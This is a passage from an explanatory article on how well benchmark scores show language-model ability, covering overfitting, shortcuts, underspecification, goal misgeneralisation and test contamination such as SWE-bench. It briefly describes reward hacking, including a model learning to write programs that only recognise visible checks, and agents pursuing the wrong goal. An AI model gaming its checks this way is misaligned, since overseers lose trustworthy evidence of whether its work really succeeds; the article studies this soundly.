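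Sutskever suggested two possible explanations. Reinforcement learning might make models too single-minded, or the people who choose its training problems might draw, perhaps inadvertently, on the evaluations they want the model to do well on at release. If models also generalise poorly from those problems, their scores will overstate how useful they are for other work. This was a conjecture based partly on what he had heard about other companies' practices.

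Sutskever compared two students. One practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours, learns every technique and becomes one of the best. The other practises for 100 hours and also does well. Sutskever and Patel both expected the second student to have the better career, and Sutskever thought models resembled the first.

The technical equivalent of Sutskever's complaint is shallow generalisation, in which a model improves on unseen problems from one benchmark but not on related benchmarks. He did not use the word "overfitting" for this, and the first student isn't overfitted in the statistical sense, because the 10,000 hours of practice will help with new problems of the same kind in next year's contest. Ellie, who memorised the answers to past exam papers, would have no such advantage.

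A developer could check for it by testing the same model before and after a round of reinforcement learning. The scores might look like these invented ones:

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Coding benchmark | 60% | 90% |
| New problems in the benchmark's style | 59% | 88% |
| Requests from working programmers | 55% | 57% |

The 88% shows that the model has not just learned the benchmark's answers. The last row supports Sutskever's explanation, because almost none of the improvement carried over to ordinary work. A rise to 80% on ordinary work would have counted against it. Outsiders rarely have both versions of a model, and without the earlier version's score, a low score on ordinary work proves little, since the work may be harder than the benchmark or its instructions vaguer.

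Others do call this overfitting. ARC Prize (2025), which runs a contest based on reasoning puzzles, connects overfitting with the common criticism that developers "benchmark max". To counter this, it scores entries on private puzzles. This stops models from learning the answers, but developers can still train them on similar puzzles.

### Optimising a proxy too hard

Patel replied to Sutskever that human researchers who were too focused on the evaluations were doing the real "reward hacking" (scoring well without doing what the score is meant to measure). This is a case of Goodhart's law: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Overfitting is another case, in which training error is the proxy for the real goal.

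A proxy can go wrong without any overfitting. Suppose a developer rewards a model whenever its program passes five checks that the model can see. Early in training, 70% of its programs pass and 65% work. Later, 99% pass but only 50% work, because the model has learned to write programs that recognise the five inputs. It does the same on new problems with new checks, so there is no generalisation gap in the reward. Even unlimited training problems of this kind would not help, because the reward itself is wrong.

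Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, measured how often a proxy goes wrong in small simulated worlds, such as grids that an agent moves across. They gave each world a true reward and a series of proxies that differed from it by varying amounts, then optimised each proxy increasingly strongly. They measured harm as the drop in true reward from its peak during optimisation to its final value, on a scale from 0 to 1.

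The true reward fell in 19.3% of the experiments. The researchers explain that the proxy and the true reward at first improve together because they roughly agree on what is better. Then the agent reaches a limit on what it can do, and the remaining ways to raise the proxy may lower the true reward. This is less likely when the two rewards are similar, so the 19.3% partly reflects the researchers' choice of proxies and can't be applied to language models. The experiments do show that optimising an imperfect proxy need not make things worse. Anyone who says it has made a language model worse should be able to name the proxy and the goal, and show that performance on the goal fell while the proxy improved.

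### Competence only near the training data

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, who created the ARC puzzles, makes the broader criticism that developers can "buy" skill at a task with enough training data, which hides how well the system itself generalises. *Neural networks for abstraction and reasoning* (2024) sets out his three kinds of generalisation. Local generalisation means handling new examples within a known domain. Broad generalisation extends to situations the system's creator could not have foreseen, and extreme generalisation to unknown tasks across an unknown range of domains. An overfitted model does worse than it could even at local generalisation, whereas Chollet's criticism applies to models that are good at local generalisation but poor at the other two kinds.

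In *How I think about LLM prompt engineering*, Chollet compares a language model to a database of millions of small programs, such as one for rewriting a poem in a given style. A prompt selects a program and supplies its input. The database is continuous, so a prompt can also select something in between the programs learned in training, and the result may be useful or nonsensical. On this account, producing a new sentence is not evidence that a model generalises broadly.

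In another interview, Patel asked Chollet what GPT-5, then unreleased, would have to do to change his mind. Chollet wanted a critical mass of cases in which a model adapts on the fly to tasks that are truly new relative to its training data. A model could meet that condition, provided that someone defines "truly new" before the test. If critics judge novelty only after seeing the results, they can attribute any success to an undiscovered similarity to the training data, and no result could disprove the claim that the model is overfitted. The test also needs familiar problems of equal difficulty, to help show whether a model fails on the new ones because of their novelty or their difficulty.

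Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026), in *ARC Prize 2025*, use "overfitting" first in its textbook sense and then, in quotation marks, for something else. They argue that a reasoning model can "overfit" even a private test if it has trained on a lot of public material and the private puzzles come from the same distribution as the public ones. In the textbook sense, a high score on new puzzles from the training distribution is evidence against overfitting. They object that such a score shows only local generalisation.

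Chollet and colleagues cite as evidence a piece of reasoning by Gemini 3 Deep Think. The prompt contained grids of numbers and did not mention ARC or colours, but the model referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, which is the colour code ARC uses. The model had evidently trained on a good deal of ARC material. They acknowledge that it is unknown how much this raised its score, and they accept that reasoning models can adapt to tasks somewhat removed from their existing knowledge.

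### Overfitted to which population?

All of this is worth taking seriously even though it doesn't fit the statistical definition, because few people want a model for new examples from its training distribution. A company cares about the requests its own staff will make next year. Benchmarks are a small and peculiar sample of such work, mostly self-contained problems with easily checked answers. A developer who adjusts the training until the scores on twenty benchmarks look good may be fitting those peculiarities, much as the cubic fitted the noise in four observations. Because this fitting happens through the developer's choices, the model's training and held-out curves can look healthy throughout.

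The main difference is that the four observations were a fair sample of what was being predicted, apart from random noise. Nobody draws benchmarks at random from the world's work, so there is no formula for how far their average might be from the true average, and adding more benchmarks of the same type may not bring it closer. But the basic test of overfitting is still whether a looser fit would have done better on the population that matters. In the invented coding scores it would not have, because tuning raised the success rate on programmers' requests from 55% to 57%. If tuning had lowered it to 50%, "overfitted to the benchmark" would be a fair description.

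Speakers can therefore use "overfitted" in its loose sense if they name the population and the comparison. Otherwise, a more specific claim is clearer.

| Claim | Technical equivalent | Test that would decide it |
|---|---|---|
| It fits its training data too closely | Overfitting | Train looser-fitting versions on the same data and compare their errors on the same held-out data |
| It repeats text it has seen | Memorisation | Compare its output with the training text, and its performance on training passages with that on similar passages left out of training |
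| It finds answers by their familiar wording | Reliance on a shortcut | Change the names, keep the structure of the problem and see how far the score falls |
| Its developers tuned it to the benchmarks | Shallow generalisation | Test versions from before and after the tuning on new problems in the benchmark's style and on related work |
| Training pushed a proxy too far | Divergence between the proxy and the goal | Measure both on the same new problems as training continues, and look for the goal getting worse while the proxy improves |
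| It works only near its training data | A large rise in error under distribution shift | Decide in advance what counts as new, then compare new and familiar problems of equal difficulty |
| It handles words without understanding them | None, if no behaviour would count as understanding | None, until the speaker says what a system that understood would do differently |

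## What a good score on familiar kinds of problem can and cannot show

When test problems come from the same distribution as the training data, a high score is strong evidence that a model will do well on further problems from that distribution. It is much weaker evidence about other problems, because two models can follow different rules and get the same score, yet give different answers to problems of another kind. People often overlook this when they conclude that a model can do mathematics because it solved new mathematics problems.

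### What 900 right answers out of 1,000 establish

Suppose a model solves 900 of 1,000 held-out problems. The standard error of its accuracy is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 1,000), or about 0.95 percentage points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 88% to 92%. If the problems were drawn independently and were not in the training data, stored answers can't explain the result. The model has learned something that works on new problems, and it should get about nine in ten right on further problems from the same population. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) compares this assurance to a contract about average performance on future data from the training distribution.

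A good score shows only how well the model does on average, even on problems from the same population as the test. If 5% of the problems involve negative numbers and the model gets all of those wrong, it can still score 90% by solving 95% of the rest. A test with 1,000 problems would contain about 50 with negative numbers, so anyone who broke the score down by type would notice the failure. Failures on rarer types are harder to catch. If a type makes up one problem in 10,000, there is about a 90% chance that the test contains none.

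### Two rules with the same score

A car park charges €1 an hour. Someone trains two models on receipts for stays of up to three hours. The first model learns that the charge is €1 for every hour. The second learns the same rule, but with a maximum charge of €3. Both predict €2 for a two-hour stay, but for a ten-hour stay the first predicts €10 and the second €3.

The two models make identical, correct predictions for stays of 0 to 3 hours, so both have zero error on any test drawn from that range. A larger test of this kind would narrow the confidence interval, but distinguishing the models takes a receipt for a longer stay, and a single four-hour one would be enough. Neither model is overfitted, because no looser fit could do better on the training distribution.

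Both y = x and the capped rule fit the receipts, so the receipts can't show which is correct. If the car park has a daily maximum of €3, the capped rule is the right one. Which rule a model learns depends on its inductive bias, the tendency of its design and training procedure to favour some rules over others that fit the data equally well.

### Models that differ only by chance

Real training procedures leave the same kind of choice open. D'Amour's group call a procedure underspecified if it could return many models with about the same held-out performance. To see how much such models differ, they trained an image classifier 50 times on ImageNet, changing only the random seed, which sets details such as the starting parameters. They tested all 50 on ordinary photographs and on harder ones.

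| Test images | Average accuracy | Standard deviation across the 50 models |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet photographs | 75.9% | 0.1 points |
| Objects in unusual settings | 25.9% | 0.2 points |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 points |
| Heavy pixelation | 19.7% | 2.4 points |

The fall in average accuracy shows how much harder the altered images are. The evidence for underspecification is in the last column, which shows that accuracy varied 24 times as much between models on pixelated images as on ordinary ones, although nobody had intended the models to differ. Accuracy on ordinary photographs was also a poor predictor of which models would do best on the altered ones.

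Language models vary in this way too. The same researchers made 100 versions of BERT, an early language model from Google, by pretraining it five times and fine-tuning each result 20 times. Each version had to work out which of two people a pronoun referred to. All scored between 96.0% and 96.5%, but they relied on gender stereotypes to very different degrees. The correlation between a version's gender preferences and the share of women in each profession ranged from 0.26 to 0.51.

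When a training procedure is underspecified, a model that also works elsewhere may have the same held-out score as models that don't, so the developer can't use that score to identify it. This differs from a flaw in the data that every good model would pick up. In one set of skin photographs, for example, doctors had drawn ink marks around lesions they thought were cancerous. The most accurate model for those photographs has to use the ink, so more training on them won't help.

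Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, make the corresponding argument about pretraining loss. They trained a small Transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on strings such as "aabb" and "aaabbb". These strings follow two rules: they have equal numbers of a's and b's, and an a never follows a b. They then gave the model beginnings that already broke the second rule, such as "abaa", and checked whether it would still make the numbers equal, in this case by adding two b's.

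The trained model kept to the rule in 43.7% of cases, averaged over 20 training runs, while untrained models never did. The researchers also trained one model with extra data that encouraged this behaviour and another with data that discouraged it. All three kinds of trained model reached the same minimal test loss, yet they differed widely in how often they kept to the rule. The loss is an average over the training distribution, so a string that never occurs there does not affect it.

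Few strings have a probability of exactly zero in web text, but very rare strings also have almost no effect on the loss. Reizinger's group proved, for a simplified model of text, that two models can have arbitrarily close losses even though only one of them can learn a task from examples in its prompt. The 43.7% is also evidence against the common criticism that models can't go beyond their training data, because the model often extended a rule to strings unlike any it was trained on, though the loss didn't reward this. A low loss therefore doesn't show whether a model can go beyond its training distribution.

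### Why training can prefer a shortcut

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, distinguish shortcuts from overfitting. An overfitted rule fails even on new examples from the training distribution, whereas a shortcut, such as relying on accidental cues in a question, works on those examples and fails only when the distribution changes.

Their simplest example is a network that learned to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In training, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network could have used shape, position or the number of white pixels, because the moons were smaller. It did well on new pictures of the same kind, but when the researchers put the shapes in other positions, its accuracy fell to that of random guessing, because it had learned to tell them apart by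 position.

Real-world images contain similar cues. Cows usually stand on grass, and some networks that recognise cows in fields fail to recognise them on a beach. Geirhos's group also describe a system that detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on X-rays from new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital, partly from a metal marker in the image, and to combine this with the hospital's pneumonia rate. More X-rays from the same hospitals would not have removed the cue.

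Models learn such rules partly because they are simple. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines a shortcut as a rule that fits all the training data and has a shorter description than the intended rule. Suppose a model has to recognise strings with some number of 0s followed by the same number of 1s, and its training data contain every string of up to four digits. Only 01 and 0011 qualify. A rule that accepts just those two strings can be simpler than one that counts digits. It classifies every training string correctly but wrongly rejects 000111.

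A standard guarantee in learning theory shows why a held-out test doesn't expose this. If a learned rule fits every training example, then with probability 1 − δ its error on new examples from the same distribution is at most

(L × ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / n

Here L is the length of the rule's description in bits and n is the number of training examples. For a 1,000-bit rule and 100,000 examples, the error is below 0.7% with 95% confidence. The formula applies equally to the intended rule and to a shortcut, and it gives the shortcut a lower error bound if the shortcut's description is shorter.

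Yang's group tested this on nested arithmetic problems in which only the last digit of each result is kept. To work out add(square(double(2)), 1), a model doubles 2 to get 4, squares it to get 16, keeps the 6 and adds 1 to get 7. One model wrote every step in a single text and could read all of it. A recursive model started a new text for each subproblem and passed back only the answer. Both used the same small network and were trained on the same problems, whose full worked solutions were at most 595 tokens long.

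| Length of the worked solution, compared with the 595-token limit | One growing text | Recursive |
|---|---|---|
| Half to the full limit | 99.6% | 99.6% |
| 1 to 1.25 times | 79.0% | 99.3% |
| 1.25 to 1.5 times | 24.5% | 99.3% |
| 2 to 2.5 times | 10.6% | 98.6% |
| More than 5 times | 9.7% | 76.4% |

The models were equally accurate on solutions of familiar length. On longer ones, the accuracy of the model with a single text fell to about 10%, the same as guessing each digit at random. A lack of capacity probably doesn't explain the drop, because the researchers proved that a network of this kind, larger by only a constant factor, can imitate the recursive procedure.

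To find out what such a model learns instead, they planted shortcuts. In one version, a number from deep inside the worked solution always equalled the final answer during training. When they broke that link, the single-text model's accuracy fell from 100% to 7%, and 93% of its answers were the planted number. The recursive model had no access to that number when it gave its final answer, and it still got 87% right. In all six experiments, the single-text model scored at least 99.7% on familiar problems and at most 14.7% once the shortcut no longer worked.

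The experiments used small networks trained on one artificial task, and the recursive design helped because the researchers knew in advance which text was irrelevant. Large language models may well learn better rules. But the experiments do show that a model can score almost 100% without learning the right rule, even when it is able to represent that rule.

### A skilled agent with the wrong goal

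The same ambiguity can affect which goal a model learns. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents to play CoinRun, a simple video game in which the player avoids enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin was the only source of reward, and in training it was always at the right-hand end of the level, so agents earned the same reward whether they learned to go to the coin or to the right-hand end.

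When the researchers moved the coin, the agent still avoided the obstacles but usually ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. Its skill had carried over to the new levels, but the goal its behaviour appeared to aim at was not the intended one. Testing on thousands of new levels with the coin in its usual place would not have revealed this. Langosco's group consider such failures potentially more dangerous than a loss of skill, because a capable agent pursuing the wrong goal can do more harm than an incompetent one can do by accident.

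In another experiment, they trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then offered it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials. Whether that was a mistake depends on whether the designers cared about shape or colour, and the training reward was consistent with either goal.

### Training on the test itself

For language models trained by reinforcement learning, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking RL Evaluation*, measured how much a model would gain from training on the test. They trained one copy of a model on a benchmark's training problems and another copy, the "oracle", on its test problems, then gave both the test. Their Oracle Performance Gap is

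(oracle's score − ordinary copy's score) / oracle's score

On HeadQA, a set of healthcare exam questions, a 7-billion-parameter model scored 52.2% before training. It scored 75.2% after training on the training problems and 75.6% after training on the test itself, and the gap between these two results was 0.5%. Across four benchmarks and two model sizes, this gap ranged from −0.8% to 1.1%. With supervised fine-tuning, where the model imitates given answers, it ranged from about 5% to 36%.

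Chen's group conclude that a problem being unseen no longer makes it a useful test of generalisation for these models. That goes a little too far, because a model that had fully mastered the method would also gain nothing from seeing the test. The difference between the two kinds of training may also arise simply because the model in this reinforcement learning setup learns only whether its final answer was right, which gives it less to memorise than a complete answer would. The small gap shows that the model had learned from the training problems nearly everything it could have learned from the test problems. It doesn't show whether the model learned a general method or a shortcut that works on both sets.

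The researchers therefore changed the problems. In one test they replaced a mathematical rule with an invented one and told the model to use it, for example by doing addition before multiplication, so that 2 + 3 × 4 is 20. The accuracy of the 7-billion-parameter model fell from 74.8% on ordinary problems to 41.2%. Reviewers checked a sample of the altered problems and found about 5% unsolvable, far too few to explain the fall. In one example, the model used the usual order of operations instead of the new one. But it applied the invented rule correctly in about two problems out of five, so it was not simply reciting. The main experiments used small models from the Qwen2.5 family, which are much weaker than current leading models, so the results don't show how far the accuracy of leading models would fall.

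### From a score to the name of an ability

Benchmarks often have ambitious labels such as "reasoning", so we also need evidence that their scores reflect the ability named. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains that mathematical reasoning is a construct, something we can't measure directly as we can a person's height. A test has construct validity if its scores are good evidence about the construct. Two signs of this are that models with higher scores on one mathematics benchmark tend to have higher scores on others, and that mathematics scores are less closely related to scores for other abilities. If training improves a model on one mathematics benchmark but not on the others (shallow generalisation), its score on that benchmark is no longer good evidence of the ability the benchmarks share.

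The choice of problems can undermine validity even when every answer is new to the model. AIME, an American mathematics competition, doesn't allow calculators, so its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) point out in *Measuring what Matters* that a high score on AIME doesn't predict how a model will do with larger numbers.

Bean's group had 29 experts review 445 language model benchmarks from leading conferences. Of the articles, 53.4% gave any evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to, and only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models. The problems came only from easily obtained material in 12.3% of the benchmarks, and partly from such material in another 27.0%. The reviewers judged GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics problems, generally valid as a test of school mathematics. They were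 more cautious about treating it as a test of logical reasoning, because the problems also require reading comprehension and arithmetic.

### Broad training data and the word "interpolation"

How much this matters in practice depends on how often a model has to leave its training distribution. A car park model trained on stays of up to 1,000 hours could have the wrong rule for longer ones without anyone noticing. Hasson, Nastase and Goldstein (2020) argue in *Direct-fit to nature* that dense and varied training data can similarly widen the range in which a neural network can interpolate (fill in between known examples), until this looks like extrapolation. Their example, a face recognition network trained on 200 million images of 8 million people, also recognises people who were not in its training data. But according to Hasson's group, it would do worse on East Asian faces if trained only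 on Western ones.

Most of what people ask a language model resembles something in its enormous body of training text. This is a good reply to the charge that a model is useless away from its training examples, but a weaker reply to doubts about which rule the model learned. A small number of examples that separate two rules can do more to prevent the wrong one than a huge number that fit both. The CoinRun levels varied a great deal in layout, but the agent still learned the wrong goal. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly improved its behaviour. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that spreading the coins over the last fifth of the level was enough for an agent to find them anywhere.

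The claim that models "only interpolate" is hard to assess because "interpolate" has several meanings. Sometimes it means fitting every training example exactly, as the cubic did with its four points. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, use a geometric definition, under which a new example counts as interpolation only if it is a weighted average of training examples. With one input, such as hours parked, that means lying between the smallest and largest values in the training data. With many inputs, it almost never happens. For points spread evenly through a 100-dimensional ball, a formula they cite implies that a model would need roughly 11 trillion training examples before new points usually counted as interpolation. By this definition, a network that recognises an ordinary new photograph of a cat is extrapolating.

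*Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks* (2022) objects that images have many pixels but often lie on a surface with far fewer dimensions. Balestriero's group had considered this and found that their result holds even for points along a single curve. Points on a circle show how both can be right. A new point between two neighbours on the circle is never a weighted average of the old points, because those averages all lie inside the circle, but it is still between its neighbours along the circle. The claim that image networks only interpolate is therefore false in the geometric sense but may be true in the sense Hasson's group use, and neither version of the claim settles whether a model can reason.

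No one can state exactly what the distribution of web-scale training data is. Reizinger's group lists how to define "out-of-distribution" for language tasks as an open problem. People who call a problem out-of-distribution for a model trained on the web usually mean that they judge it to be rare or unlike the training text, and the model's critics and defenders can disagree about the same problem. Researchers can avoid this dispute by training smaller models on data they know completely.

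### What a failure leaves open

A low score on unfamiliar problems is also ambiguous. Suppose a model uses the right method and carries out each step correctly 99% of the time, but can't catch its mistakes. It will solve about 90% of ten-step problems and 37% of hundred-step problems. Someone who saw only the scores might conclude that the model could reason about short problems but not long ones, even though it used the same method for both. Unfamiliar problems may also require a fact the model lacks, or an answer format it handles badly. Bean's group recommend testing such requirements separately.

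The wrong answers can help distinguish between these explanations. Occasional slips should produce a variety of wrong answers, while a model using a shortcut should give the particular wrong answer that the shortcut leads to. In the experiments with planted shortcuts, between 70% and 99% of the answers from the model with a single text matched the shortcut. This is much stronger evidence about the rule the model had learned than its low accuracy alone.

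## Checking whether the test was in the training data

For the rent model, anyone could check for contamination (test problems in the training data) by comparing two lists of flats. Checking is harder for a large language model because its training text runs to trillions of tokens, most developers keep that text private, and a test problem can appear in it reworded or in another programming language. Even if a problem was in the training data, the model may not have memorised any of it, so researchers also need a way to measure memorisation.

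### Three measures of memorisation

Researchers usually check whether the model can recite the text. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022) calls a string extractable if it follows some passage in the training data and the model reproduces it exactly when prompted with that passage, picking the most likely token at each step. For example, if the training data contains "My phone number is 555-6789" and the model completes "My phone number is" with "555-6789", the number is extractable with four words of context. Researchers commonly prompt with 50 tokens and require the next 50 to match, as *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) notes. Longer prompts can extract passages that shorter ones don't, according to *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025).

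A model can reproduce a training passage without having memorised it, if the passage is predictable. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, point out that a model can give the answer to a sum it has never seen. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, account for this by running the same procedure on similar text that the model can't have seen. They prompted OLMo 2 32B, whose training data are public, with passages from Wikipedia and checked the next 10 tokens. The model reproduced text from articles written after its training about 24% as often as text from its training data, so roughly a quarter of the apparent memorisation was ordinary prediction.

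The unseen passages serve as controls, and each claim of memorisation gets a p-value:

p = (1 + number of controls with at least as high a probability) / (number of controls + 1)

With 99 controls, a passage more probable than all of them gets p = 0.01. A passage's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so even a tiny value can be suspiciously high. For the books that Cooper's group tested on Llama 3.1 70B, the threshold for a 50-token passage was between 10⁻²⁷ and 10⁻²¹. A model that gives each correct token a probability of about 29% reaches 10⁻²⁷. At such probabilities, nobody would ever see the model recite the passage, so a failure to recite is no evidence that the text was missing from the training data.

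Counterfactual memorisation comes closer to what someone reading a test score wants to know. Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, define it for a training example x as

mem(x) = average accuracy on x after training with x − average accuracy on x after training without x

To measure how much training on a document helps a model predict it, researchers trained 400 small models on each of three text collections, giving every model a random quarter of the documents. Models trained on one news report predicted 28 percentage points more of its tokens correctly than the other models did. For a notice about stock options, the gap was only 4 points, because many notices with the same wording and different company names remained in the data. Training hundreds of versions of a leading model would be too expensive. A test problem with fifty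 copies on the web would also show a small gap unless the researchers removed all fifty together.

The third measure is capacity, the total amount a model can memorise. Morris's group trained models on random strings, which contain no pattern to learn. A random string of 100 bits takes 100 bits to write down. If someone who has the trained model needs only 20 bits to write it down, the model has stored the other 80. The group enlarged the training set until the total stored stopped rising, then divided that total by the number of parameters and got about 3.6 bits per parameter. Other estimates are lower. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an estimate of about 2 bits based on artificial facts, and *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports 0.78 from random data with another family of small models.

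Capacity limits how much a model can memorise, but doesn't determine which data it memorises. If the figure of 3.6 bits per parameter holds for a model with 8 billion parameters, the model can store about 29 billion bits, or 0.002 bits for each token in a training set of 15 trillion, so it can't have memorised more than a small fraction of that set. But the test set of the MATH benchmark, which contains 5,000 competition problems, has only about 1.4 million tokens. Even at five bits per token, storing all of it would use about one four-thousandth of the model's capacity.

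### Matching strings

Developers usually guard against contamination by deleting training documents that share a long run of text with a test problem. The run was 13 words for GPT-3 and 50 characters for GPT-4. This method misses paraphrases. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) acknowledges this difficulty for MATH, since people discuss its problems online and can reword them in ways that are hard to detect.

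Checks can also miss exact copies of test problems. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) examined the training data of Olmo 3, which its developers publish. The reinforcement learning data contained exact copies of at least 49.5% of the problems in ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles on which the developers reported the model's score. That score rose from 28.4% to 32.9% during reinforcement learning. The developers have since corrected the error.

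### Searching by meaning

Spiesberger's group mainly looked for semantic duplicates, which they define as training examples that differ in wording from a test problem but teach its solution. One problem in MBPP, a set of beginners' Python exercises, is to write a function that flattens a nested list. The training data contained a different program that does the same job, with almost no text in common.

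To find such pairs, the researchers used an embedding model, which converts a text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. They converted all of Olmo 3's data for the later stages of training and a random 1% of its pretraining data, about 260 gigabytes of text. For each test problem, they took close matches and had a language model judge whether each one was a duplicate. A stronger model rechecked the pairs the first had accepted. They did this for MBPP and for CodeForces, a set of harder problems from programming contests, and then ran published filters on the duplicates.

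| | CodeForces | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| Problems with a duplicate among the 100 closest matches | 76% | 100% |
| Problems whose closest match is a duplicate | 28% | 90% |
| Duplicates that the best single filter removes | 6.5% | 0.3% |
| Duplicates that all the filters together remove | 10.9% | 0.6% |

The percentages in the first row are sensitive to false alarms. If a judge wrongly accepted 1% of unrelated pairs, independently of each other, it would report a duplicate for 63% of problems that had 100 candidates and no real duplicate. In a sample of 190 pairs labelled by people, the judge accepted up to 5.5% of the unrelated pairs and missed 30% of one type of CodeForces duplicate. The researchers call their figures lower bounds because of the misses and the small pretraining sample, but this is right only if the recheck removed nearly all the false alarms. The second row depends much less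 on such errors.

An embedding search also finds texts that share only a topic with the test problem, so it needs a judge to pick out the real duplicates. Outsiders can run it only on a model whose training data is public. Finding a duplicate doesn't show that it affected the score. Duplicates of simple problems are to be expected, since any large collection of Python code will contain a function that flattens a list, and a human programmer will have come across one too.

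### Prompting the model to recite

When the training data are private, researchers can show a model part of a test problem and see whether it supplies the rest. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave Alibaba's open model Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each problem in MATH-500, a selection from MATH. The model completed 54.6% of the problems word for word and answered 53.6% correctly. The figures for Llama 3.1 8B, a Meta model of similar size, were 3.8% and 2.4%.

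The researchers used newer problems as a control. Qwen completed 20% of the problems from the 2024 AIME competition and none from 2025. When the researchers showed it 80% of each problem, it completed 57% of the 2024 problems and 17% of the 2025 ones, so some endings are easy to guess. Without the 2025 problems, the researchers might have mistaken such guesses for memory.

These results undermined reinforcement learning studies by several groups, which had reported that Qwen2.5 models got better at mathematics even when the reward for each answer was random or wrong, while Llama models gained little or nothing. When Wu's group repeated the experiment on newly generated arithmetic problems, correct rewards improved Qwen's results steadily, but random rewards produced no reliable gain. The group concluded that on MATH-500, random rewards had helped the model retrieve answers it had memorised.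 Part of the apparent gain arose because the model did much worse with the standard chat format than without it, and training largely corrected this.

Contamination is probably not the whole explanation, though. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) also used newly generated problems, but with two versions of OLMo 2 7B, one from the end of pretraining and one from slightly later, after some training on more task-focused text. Both versions trained on the same stored answers with the same random rewards. When the later version had produced those answers, it gained an average of 13.7 percentage points over 16 runs, while the earlier version gained 2.9. Mao's group think that random rewards can bring out an ability the model already has but doesn't fully use. The model could not have memorised answers to new problems, but the task-focused text may have given the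 later version practice on the same type of problem. Wu's evidence that MATH-500 was a poor test for Qwen still stands.

Recitation tests can't detect semantic duplicates, since a model that learned a solution from a paraphrase can't be expected to reproduce the original wording. Membership inference doesn't require recitation. It usually involves checking whether the model's loss on a text is unusually low, but Morris's group predict that most current models have trained on too much data for the method to work reliably on an average passage.

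### SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro

The best-known case of contamination involves SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that OpenAI had promoted. Released in August 2024, it consists of 500 real problems from twelve open-source Python projects. The model gets a description of the problem and the code from before the fix, and it succeeds if its own fix passes the project's tests. Both the problems and the fixes are on the web. In *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, Brand and Denain (2025) rated the risk of contamination as high. Half the problems dated from 2020 or earlier, and nearly half came from a single project, the web framework Django. They also estimated that 5% to 10% of the tasks were faulty.

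In February 2026 OpenAI advised developers to stop reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that OpenAI's model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and 59.4% of the tasks had serious faults in their tests or descriptions. In one task, the tests call a function named `get_annotation`, which the description never mentions, so a correct fix that uses another name fails. OpenAI chose tasks that a model found hard, so the 59.4% rate can't be applied to the whole benchmark, but the 82 faulty tasks alone make up 16% of it.

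Faults like this give an advantage to models that have seen the original fix. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible from their descriptions alone. One task required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description didn't ask for. The model's written reasoning included a note that Django may have added the parameter around version 4.1.

OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models for up to 15 turns per task to see what they could recite. Given a fragment of a description, GPT-5.2 produced the exact condition the fix had added. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced another fix from the task's ID alone. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment and several lines of code, but these were lines the fix had deleted, which the model would have seen during the test anyway, so this example shows only that it had memorised part of the project. The examples show that models had seen some of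 the fixes, but OpenAI did not estimate how many points this added to their scores.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, where it had found fewer and milder signs of contamination. The best score on that benchmark's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) reports that OpenAI audited the benchmark in July 2026. Of the 286 tasks that an automatic filter flagged as suspect, a researcher working with AI agents judged 200 broken, and a panel of engineers judged 249 broken. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* therefore puts the share of broken tasks at about 30% and retracts the recommendation.

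If 30% of a benchmark's tasks are broken, a model that scores 80.3% must have passed at least about a third of the broken ones. Some of these have tests so lenient that an incomplete fix passes. Others have overly strict tests, and the model may have guessed or remembered what they required. Ganhotra reports that OpenAI did not publish its verdicts on individual tasks, so outsiders can't recalculate scores on the sound ones. He also notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have mentioned signs of memorisation in footnotes to their own SWE-bench scores.

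### Comparing with a control benchmark

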